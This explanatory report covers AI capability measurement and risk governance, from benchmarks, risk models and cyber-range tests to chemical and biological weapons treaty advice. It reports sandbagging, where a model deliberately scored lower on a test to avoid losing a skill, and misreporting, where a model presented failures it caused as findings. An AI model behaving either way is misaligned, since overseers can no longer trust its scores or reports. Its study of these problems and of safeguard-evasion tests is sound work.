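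A high score may also come from contamination, when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out, so scores can rise faster than ability. Researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests. Many tests have other faults too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had just examined eight benchmarks and had verified one, judged three flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four.

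### Scores and real work

Epoch AI has also tried to hand its own work to AI. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They stress that this is a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

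*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the same overall result for the November round, in which none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, a difference that an employer relying on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have missed, because the two models score about the same on it.

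"None on any task" also understates what models can do, because Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. If the group keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will always fail the ones that remain. The number of tasks removed each year would be a better trend to follow.

METR found a similar weakness in November, when it added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs good enough to use. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below that bar a year earlier.

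The strongest criticism of extrapolated horizons comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam estimates the horizon on real work, at an 80 per cent success rate, to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

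Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Some of the tasks employees hand over may also be impossible. If 15 per cent are, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, so its measured horizon will be very short. OpenAI does agree that its models perform worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

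Naam finds that the gap between tests and real work is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. A constant gap would matter less for forecasting, because it would change the horizon's level but not its doubling time. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap keeps widening, forecasts for real work need a longer doubling time than forecasts for tests.

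### Acting on levels instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect measures at once, including time horizons, private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) already does this. It based its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on a task in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model, and on answers from Anthropic's staff. It concluded that the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

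Sarma and colleagues suggest limiting contamination through tests with new questions every month and test sets under strict access controls, run by organisations outside the AI companies. OpenAI did something similar in-house for GPT-6 Astra, with a cybersecurity test built from software flaws of the previous three months.

They also advise governments to tie decisions to observed AI capabilities. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. AI developers' capability thresholds also tie decisions to what AI can do.

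Suppose a ministry wants a rule in force when the horizon reaches 40 hours, and the horizon is now one hour. If the doubling time is d, the wait is d × log₂(40), which is about 37 months if d is seven months and 21 if d is four. A ministry that fixed the date using the slower trend could be 16 months late. One that started drafting only when the horizon reached 40 hours would avoid that mistake, but would still be late if the rule took a year to write. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, so drafting should start when the horizon reaches five hours.

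Officials also have to decide in advance how to treat uncertain measurements. Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours would not have set off a 40-hour trigger, but the upper end of its range would have. A trigger also works only if someone outside the company can tell when AI has reached it. Companies' internal models are often more capable than the ones they release, and when METR examined progress inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

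## Risk models and tests run before release

A ministry that ties a rule to an AI system's test score still has to decide which score is dangerous. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that a capability is a source of risk and that its score is only one input to an estimate of harm. The harm also depends on how many people would misuse the capability, whom they would target and what defences they would meet. A risk model breaks the path from hazard to harm into steps that people can estimate separately, which lets them quantify a harm that has never happened.

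### Forwards from a cause, backwards from a harm

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later step, usually into success and failure. Suppose people attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, and each attempt must get through three steps, with success rates of 10%, 20% and 5%. About 100 attempts get through the first step, 20 through the second and one through the third, so the expected harm is one successful attack a year. If an AI model doubles the success rate at every step, 200 attempts get through the first, 80 through the second and eight through the third. A safeguard that halved the success rate at one step would only reduce the expected number of successful attacks to four a year.

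A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear inspectors do something similar in acquisition path analysis, which lists the routes by which a state could obtain a weapon. Suppose the harm is that a criminal gets dangerous help from a company's AI model. This happens if the model fails to refuse and a separate filter also misses the request, or if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards. Say the chances of these three events are 10, 5 and 1 per cent respectively. If the first two are independent, the chance of both happening is 0.5 per cent, and adding theft gives about 1.5 per cent. Even a perfect filter would remove only a third of the risk, so this company has more to gain from preventing theft.

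### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances works only if each one applies to the attempts that have already got through the earlier steps. Analysts often know only the average for all attempts, which can mislead them badly. In the first example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts could get through the first step, 200 the second and 50 the third. If the 50 that could get through the third step could also get through the other two, because skilled groups make them, there will be 50 successful attacks a year instead of the one that multiplying the averages gives. If no attempt could get through all three, there will be none.

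AI can make the steps more dependent on each other, because one model may help with all of them, and a single way around its safeguards may unlock all of that help. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. In Touzet and colleagues' example of fraudulent emails, the failure of the first 100 attempts shapes the next one. A risk model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

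Analysts can show such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the chance of each event depends on the events that lead to it. For uncertain inputs, they use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary. The simulation cannot correct a range that the experts got wrong.

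### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one narrow danger, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of training (biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else);
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
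- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Righetti then assumed that AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan attacks. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90 per cent ranges.

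| Estimate for one year | Without such AI | With it, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's upper estimate for the chance of an epidemic with AI is more than 80 times the lower one. The proportional increase due to AI is less uncertain than the chance itself, because some of the most uncertain inputs, such as the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, are the same with and without AI. Righetti and the reviewers agree that AI would make such an epidemic six or seven times as likely. But the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report, so their estimates may have stayed close to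 Righetti's.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. A company can therefore compare the estimate with a threshold it has already set, although the range of possible deaths extends both above and below that threshold.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It first estimates these inputs for a world without useful AI, then considers how each would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests.

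Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on a language model to simulate five invented experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the human estimates of the increase in damage were much higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

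In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two it seemed to reduce it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers could bypass every safeguard and that defenders would not improve, which pushes the estimates up. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures so that experts who disagree can identify which number they disagree about, which is hard to do with a verbal warning.

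### From a proposal to capability thresholds

Risk models show developers which capabilities to look for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes, proposed that developers test for these capabilities as an early warning. One set of tests would show whether an AI model could do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or help with weapons, and another would show whether it was inclined to do so. Developers would begin testing during training and use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how well to protect it from theft.

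AI companies have since written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model. OODA Loop, a security news site, later quoted OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level.

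The rating required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI reported in September that, in tests designed to get round the models' defences, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of forbidden requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. At Astra's rate, if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a six in ten chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI monitors high-risk accounts more closely and refuses them a broader range of requests, which should make repeated attempts harder.

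Some governments now require such frameworks. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Touzet and colleagues note that an EU code of practice asks its signatories to model systemic risks.

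Murray and colleagues object that a capability threshold does not measure risk, so a company whose model crosses one cannot show how much its safeguards reduce the danger or whether they are sufficient. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends asking how an AI model's performance changes a credible path to harm. An experiment is the most direct way to find out how much a model would help a novice trying to make a virus.

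### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Righetti defined the threshold for laboratory help by the result of a randomised trial, and later helped to run one. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The AI companies' usual safety filters were off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that represent the steps in making a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

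Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, far fewer than the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey had expected. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), and the group generally got further through the procedures. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

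With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the baseline success rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts see such baselines as a general problem, partly because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to measure.

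The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the nine successes, puts the effect of AI on the success rate between a decrease of 10 percentage points and an increase of 7. Righetti's threshold was an increase of 10 points, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached it, at least for people like the participants doing a simplified version of the work.

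This result does not show what later models can do. Participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The models often proposed the wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that better models may stop making. Clumsy hands and poor sterile technique may be harder for software to correct. Users may also have become better at asking for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They published it about six months after the trial ended, so even promptly published results cover models that companies have already begun to replace.

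### Britain's simulated networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the AI can carry out the whole attack on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls these networks cyber ranges. The first, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete the attack. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model had also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower".

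| Reported in 2026 | Range | AI model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
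| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. Two equally good models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such tests. The December result is much clearer, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would complete all 12 attempts only about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra has 11 attempts because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

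AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range as a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

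Thesis9 also lists the main reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the AI a head start. In an event tree, the result would raise the estimated chance that an attack on an unwatched network succeeds. The test did not measure how many criminals could get an unrestricted version, or how often defenders would notice them in time.

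### Sudden jumps and hidden abilities

On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding, with no scores in between as a warning. A small improvement in reliability at each step can produce a jump like this when an attack has many steps. If an AI model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it completes them all about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, this rises to 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent, to 72 per cent. Counting the steps completed therefore gives earlier warning than counting full successes. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, although most of its attempts failed.

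Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting when a test score is still below the dangerous level. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for new tests whenever the effective computing power used in training had grown fourfold, and for a margin equivalent to sixfold growth. As long as capability rose smoothly with computing power, a model could not cross the margin between two tests. However, wide margins restrict some harmless models. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, calls for better quantitative risk assessment, partly to reduce the need for wide margins.

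Tests during training give earlier notice than a single test before release, but they still measure only models that exist. Murray and colleagues' method can produce estimates for scores higher than any model has reached, though those estimates rest on expert judgement. Developers need to repeat the tests when they update a model. AISI's May results came from a later version of Mythos Preview, and AISI noted that such updates can meaningfully change its estimates.

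An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes deliberately did worse on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A wider safety margin is little help if the model has lowered its own score. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or briefly train it on the task and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. Both methods require more access than an ordinary customer has.

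Outside assessors have less reason than a developer's staff to hope for a low score, but their results can differ. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The results do not contradict each other, because the targets differed and AISI's setup error may have helped the model, but a regulator who had seen only one of them could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's abilities.

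## Scientific reviews under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

A laboratory trial or a simulated cyberattack affects a weapons treaty only if someone explains to its members what the result means for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing board of scientists to do this. The Biological Weapons Convention, which is two decades older, has no such board, and its members have been negotiating over one since their 2022 review conference.

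### A standing board for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. Its Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. According to UNIDIR (2026), their terms rotate, and an informal balance of regions and gender helps the board stay independent and legitimate.

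OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the board noticed AI early but moved slowly. The board advised the organisation in 2018 to keep assessing AI, held a two-day workshop on it in 2022, and recommended close monitoring in 2023. In July 2024 the Director-General announced a temporary working group of board members and outside experts to study AI by a deadline.

The AI group worked from January to December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included board members and people from universities and industry. They met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, with online meetings in between. They heard 26 presentations, including three by OPCW staff who explained what inspectors need. Four subgroups covered chemical synthesis and automation; data reliability and protection; chemical property prediction and the combination of sensor readings; and simulation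 and training.

The group's report of March 2026 makes 16 recommendations.

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Follow the spread of automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | Keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis |
| Verification | 3 | Use AI to process the declarations that states submit |
| Readiness and training | 5 | Hire data scientists and software engineers |
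| Capacity building | 2 | Pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are not |

Half of the recommendations (numbers 7 to 14) concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Nearly all are addressed to the organisation and its staff, whereas the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters addressed most of its recommendations to states. OPCW staff can start on many of them without a new agreement among governments, though they will need money.

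### AI-aided chemistry and automated laboratories

Making a highly toxic chemical used to require tacit knowledge, which chemists acquire by fixing failed experiments. The AI group found that software now does part of this work. Retrosynthesis tools start from a molecule and work back to simpler ingredients and the steps that join them. Other tools propose new molecules with chosen properties. The OPCW report describes a 2022 study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, and it generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The researchers did not have to obtain the ingredients, make the chemicals or handle them safely.

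Automated laboratories could remove some of those obstacles. A cloud laboratory carries out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. Advanced research centres own most of this equipment, and a RAND study identified only 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. The AI group expects such laboratories to spread.

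Cloud laboratories matter for inspections because governments have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, and a cloud laboratory's customers need not buy either. Signs of misuse may instead appear in the records of the laboratory or the software company, for example as a run of unusual queries. The AI group therefore recommended that the OPCW work with experts from member states to draw up a list of warning signs.

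Such a list could produce many false alarms. If one user in 100,000 has bad intentions, and a warning sign wrongly flags one innocent user in 100, officials would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one. Requiring two or three unrelated signs would reduce that number. Companies would also have to share the records, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so for now it can only persuade them. Some of the tools are also free to download and run on a private computer.

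The group also wants the OPCW to use AI to search for weaknesses in the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that are subject to declarations and inspections. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, but inspectors concentrate on the listed ones. A search could find dangerous chemicals, or ways to make them, that the schedules don't cover. The results would be just as useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to decide beforehand who may see them.

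### What the AI group left out

The group concentrated on matters directly relevant to the OPCW "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This focus was reasonable because its instructions covered the current state of the art and near-term progress, it had one year, and its main readers run inspections. The group also avoided the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised.

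But what counts as speculative in AI changes quickly. The group describes AI agents that pursue broad goals for long periods and try several strategies in parallel with little human guidance, which would have sounded speculative a few years earlier. Because the treaty has unlimited duration, someone also needs to ask what would happen if AI could one day run a whole laboratory without an expert. The group could have posed that as a hypothetical question and listed what the OPCW would need to change.

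An older case shows the danger of waiting for evidence. Before the treaty's 2013 review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board said that it had too little information to comment on Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that a former Soviet scientist had described in public. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury, and member states added the family to the schedules the following year. The board was honest about what it knew, but scientists who rely on open evidence will usually learn about a secret programme late.

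The AI group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". Its own timetable supports this, since six months passed between its last full meeting and publication. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it almost tripled in that time. Progress in chemistry may be slower, but the group was also describing general-purpose AI.

Its proposals are weaker than its analysis of the problem. It suggests periodic assessments by staff, expert meetings or small groups within the board, but doesn't say how often these should happen or who is responsible. After similar advice in 2018, four years passed before the workshop was held. A fixed annual date for reviews would help, as would an agreed event that prompts an earlier review, such as the first automated laboratory offering chemical synthesis to unidentified customers.

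### The biological treaty and the Trieste simulation

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a small support unit. Its members review scientific developments at conferences every five years and at meetings in between, relying on papers from governments and briefings by academies, institutes and campaign groups. The quality of the advice therefore depends on who offers it and which diplomats attend.

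Diplomats also change posts. Several organisations taught them how scientific advisory bodies work before the 2022 conference, but Richard Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that perhaps only a handful of those people were still taking part by February 2026. Governments would still reassign their diplomats if there were a permanent board, but newcomers would find people there who remembered the earlier work.

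In February 2024 scientists in Trieste, Italy, tried out a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies, organised the exercise with the US National Academies and describes it in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. The exercise tested a hybrid design, in which an open body lets experts from every member state gather information and a small body then studies it in depth. The organisers had held an online meeting in the open format in November 2023 to narrow the questions. In Trieste, 38 participants from 32 countries played the small body for two days. They heard three briefings on AI, discussed them together, and split into two groups to consider how AI could help or harm biological security and international cooperation.

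They considered AI-aided protein design immediately relevant to the treaty, because a tool for designing medicines might also design toxins, and suggested that a temporary working group study it. They noted that AI produces only designs, so an attacker would still need a laboratory and skilled staff to make an organism, and they knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Their other suggestions included a standing agenda item on AI and a short primer for diplomats.

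Parts of their assessment soon became outdated. One limitation the participants listed was that protein design tools did not extend to more complex systems such as viruses. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty's negotiations opened a session by mentioning reports that people had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. The participants had warned that some limitations might not last, and a body that met every year could have corrected the list of limitations.

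The exercise was a weaker test of the hybrid design. The small groups raised many of the same points as the open meeting. The InterAcademy Partnership sees this as a sign of how broad the subject is, but two days and four very general questions may also have given the small groups little chance to go deeper. The organisers chose the participants, who did not try to agree on recommendations. A real body would have to choose its members and agree on recommendations under government scrutiny, which is most of the difficulty.

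### What the 2026 sessions settled

The 2022 conference asked a Working Group of all member states to recommend how to set up the scientific body and a second body to promote international cooperation. The group also had to discuss verification and other subjects, all in 60 working days over four years. The current draft follows the hybrid design, with an open Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee and temporary working groups.

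The Working Group met in February and August 2026. The latest outcome is in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of CBW Events reports by Guthrie.

| Part of the scientific body | After the August session |
|---|---|
| Reports | Agreed: one to member states each year, and a compilation for each five-yearly review conference |
| Topics for the Review Group | Agreed |
| Temporary working groups | Agreed: they may exist for a specific time |
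| Reporting Committee | Agreed: its composition, and how to replace a member who leaves |
| Officers who run the body | Mostly agreed, with two points open |
| Role of consensus in its decisions | Open |
| Role of the annual meeting of member states | Open |

All of this agreement is provisional, because no state has to stand by any part of the report unless the Working Group adopts the whole of it. The group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Anything that conference does not set up might have to wait until 2032.

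The share of agreed text may overstate how close success is. About half of the draft was agreed in December 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). Including text that delegates had accepted informally, the share was about 75 per cent at the end of February and 93.5 per cent after the August session. But the chair had set aside the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus, and the few paragraphs on them may decide whether the body can work.

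If every new study needed the consent of all of the treaty's roughly 190 members, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a study would go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁹⁰). In the OPCW, the Director-General could set up the AI group without unanimous consent. Supporters of consensus reply that states are more likely to act on advice from a body they all accept. That is a good reason to have states agree on the body's rules, but a much weaker reason to let any state stop scientists from studying a subject.

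Even an established body could lose its mandate. Under the draft read out at the August session, the review conference would decide whether to renew it, according to a United Nations transcript. If that decision required consensus, one state could end the mandate by blocking renewal.

Guthrie attributes the delay to a few delegations and says Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also stood alone at times, for instance on a compromise about regional and gender balance among the experts. Delegations are often divided over trade in biotechnology rather than over the science. Many developing countries want easier access to it, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. Delegates have matched the texts on the two new bodies to each other, so a dispute about export licences can delay scientific advice.

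The experts' independence was a smaller problem. Delegates have long agreed that experts should act as individuals, but in August they could not settle what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, thinks the risk to their reputation already makes experts take conflict-of-interest declarations seriously. That risk may be a weaker deterrent for an expert whose career depends on the government concerned.

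### Looking for the signs of a biological weapons programme

The scientific body would not check whether states comply with the treaty. VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, and King's College London have studied how someone could, by adapting the acquisition path analysis that nuclear inspectors use. UNIDIR reports that they applied it to hypothetical biological weapons programmes in roughly this order:

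1. They mapped the paths from acquiring an agent to turning it into a weapon.
2. For the steps on each path, they identified "observables", the signs that an outsider could detect.
3. They assessed how well different monitoring measures would pick up those signs.
4. They tried the treaty's existing confidence-building measures, under which states exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories.

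The existing measures left important gaps. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, they show what the measures could miss, but not how often states hide programmes. A diplomat can still use the results without knowing which technology will come next, because the comparison shows which extra measure would close a gap and how costly and intrusive it would be.

The analysis also helps with choosing combinations of measures, which tend to reveal more when they detect different signs. Suppose annual reports would reveal a secret programme 30 per cent of the time and visits 50 per cent. If the two were independent, together they would reveal it 65 per cent of the time. If both depended on noticing the same building, the reports might add nothing to the visits, and the total would stay at 50 per cent.

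The paths to a biological weapon are harder to map than the paths to a nuclear one. Every nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Biological agents can be grown from a small sample, and most of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and industry. Automated laboratories would again change what inspectors can observe, so analysts would have to revise their maps every few years.

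### Monitoring beyond the two treaties

Several UN efforts follow science more widely. In one, the Secretary-General reports to the General Assembly on developments that could affect weapons and warfare. The July 2025 report, *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (United Nations, 2025), also covers what other intergovernmental forums are doing. It gives diplomats a useful overview of the field, but it cannot cover one treaty in as much detail as the OPCW's group did in a year.

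UNIDIR's Science and Technology Watchtower is meant to scan continuously. UNIDIR (2026) describes it as a three-year project launched in October 2025 with European Union support. It looks for developments relevant to weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, and information and communications technology, and assesses what they could mean for security. Three expert networks, on conventional, nuclear, and chemical and biological weapons, are due to test monitoring methods and publish regular assessments. The project's subjects include the growing military use of 3D printing.

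The project partly fills the gap that the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters left when it decided not to propose a permanent monitoring body. Because it is a research project, it can choose a subject without consensus among states. But it has no formal place in any treaty, so states are free to ignore it, and it will need new funding after three years.

UNIDIR also publishes studies of single technologies. In October 2025 it announced a discussion of agentic AI, which UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) defines as systems that pursue objectives and act on their own to achieve them. On 5 November 2026 it published a full study, *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which examines what such systems can do, the risks they pose to peace and security, and ways to govern them. The study came about a year after the announcement, which is quick for a research institute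 but slow compared with progress in AI. Institutes could publish a short brief first and the full study later.

The largest new body is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. According to UN India's *AI explained*, its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific rather than regulatory role. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) appeared on 1 July 2026 and covers AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in fields including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

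The panel can report every year without asking states to approve each finding, and it plans shorter briefs on particular themes. But the same few people take part in several of these bodies. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member, briefed the Trieste simulation, and Jonathan Forman, who played the science adviser there, co-chairs the Watchtower's network on chemical and biological weapons. This overlap carries experience from one body to the next, but it also makes agreement between two of them weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups.

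Speakers at a UNIDIR meeting in August 2026 said that scientific advice has an impact only after someone translates it for diplomats. They recommended short briefs and informal conversations. The OPCW's AI group opened its 120-page report with a one-page summary in plain language. The UN panel published its report five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, which left small delegations little time to read it. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), Stiefel and Essix suggest that outside organisations do some of the translating, since many delegations to the biological treaty have few staff.

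Translation can also hide disagreement among experts. The OPCW's AI group adopted its findings by consensus, and Hotchkiss and Mousannif, in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, call its analysis "policy-neutral", with political considerations left to the Director-General and member states. That protects the scientists from accusations of taking sides, but ministers also need to know whether the experts were nearly unanimous or had settled for wording everyone could accept. Speakers at the UNIDIR meeting thought recording dissenting views in a final report was legitimate and often more useful. A brief for diplomats could state in one sentence what most members expect, and in another what the rest expect and why.

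## Weapons debated or banned before they were used

Scientists can advise diplomats for decades without any government accepting a new limit on its weapons. In the best-known exception, states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army is known to have used them on a significant scale. States also banned bombing from balloons in 1899, but that ban soon lapsed. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty.

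### The blinding laser protocol

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser needs little power to blind someone, because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, where the light is roughly 100,000 times as intense as at the pupil. A short pulse can burn the retina before the person blinks.

Several countries built lasers to target eyes or optical equipment. Britain sent one to the Falklands in 1982 to dazzle pilots, but did not use it. The US Army reportedly took two prototypes of Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser for disabling optical sights, to the Gulf in 1991 but did not fire them in combat. The Army then developed a rifle-mounted version, the Laser Countermeasure System, which could also injure anyone looking through the sight. In 1995 a Chinese state company advertised the ZM-87, a portable laser that it said could injure eyes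 two to three kilometres away.

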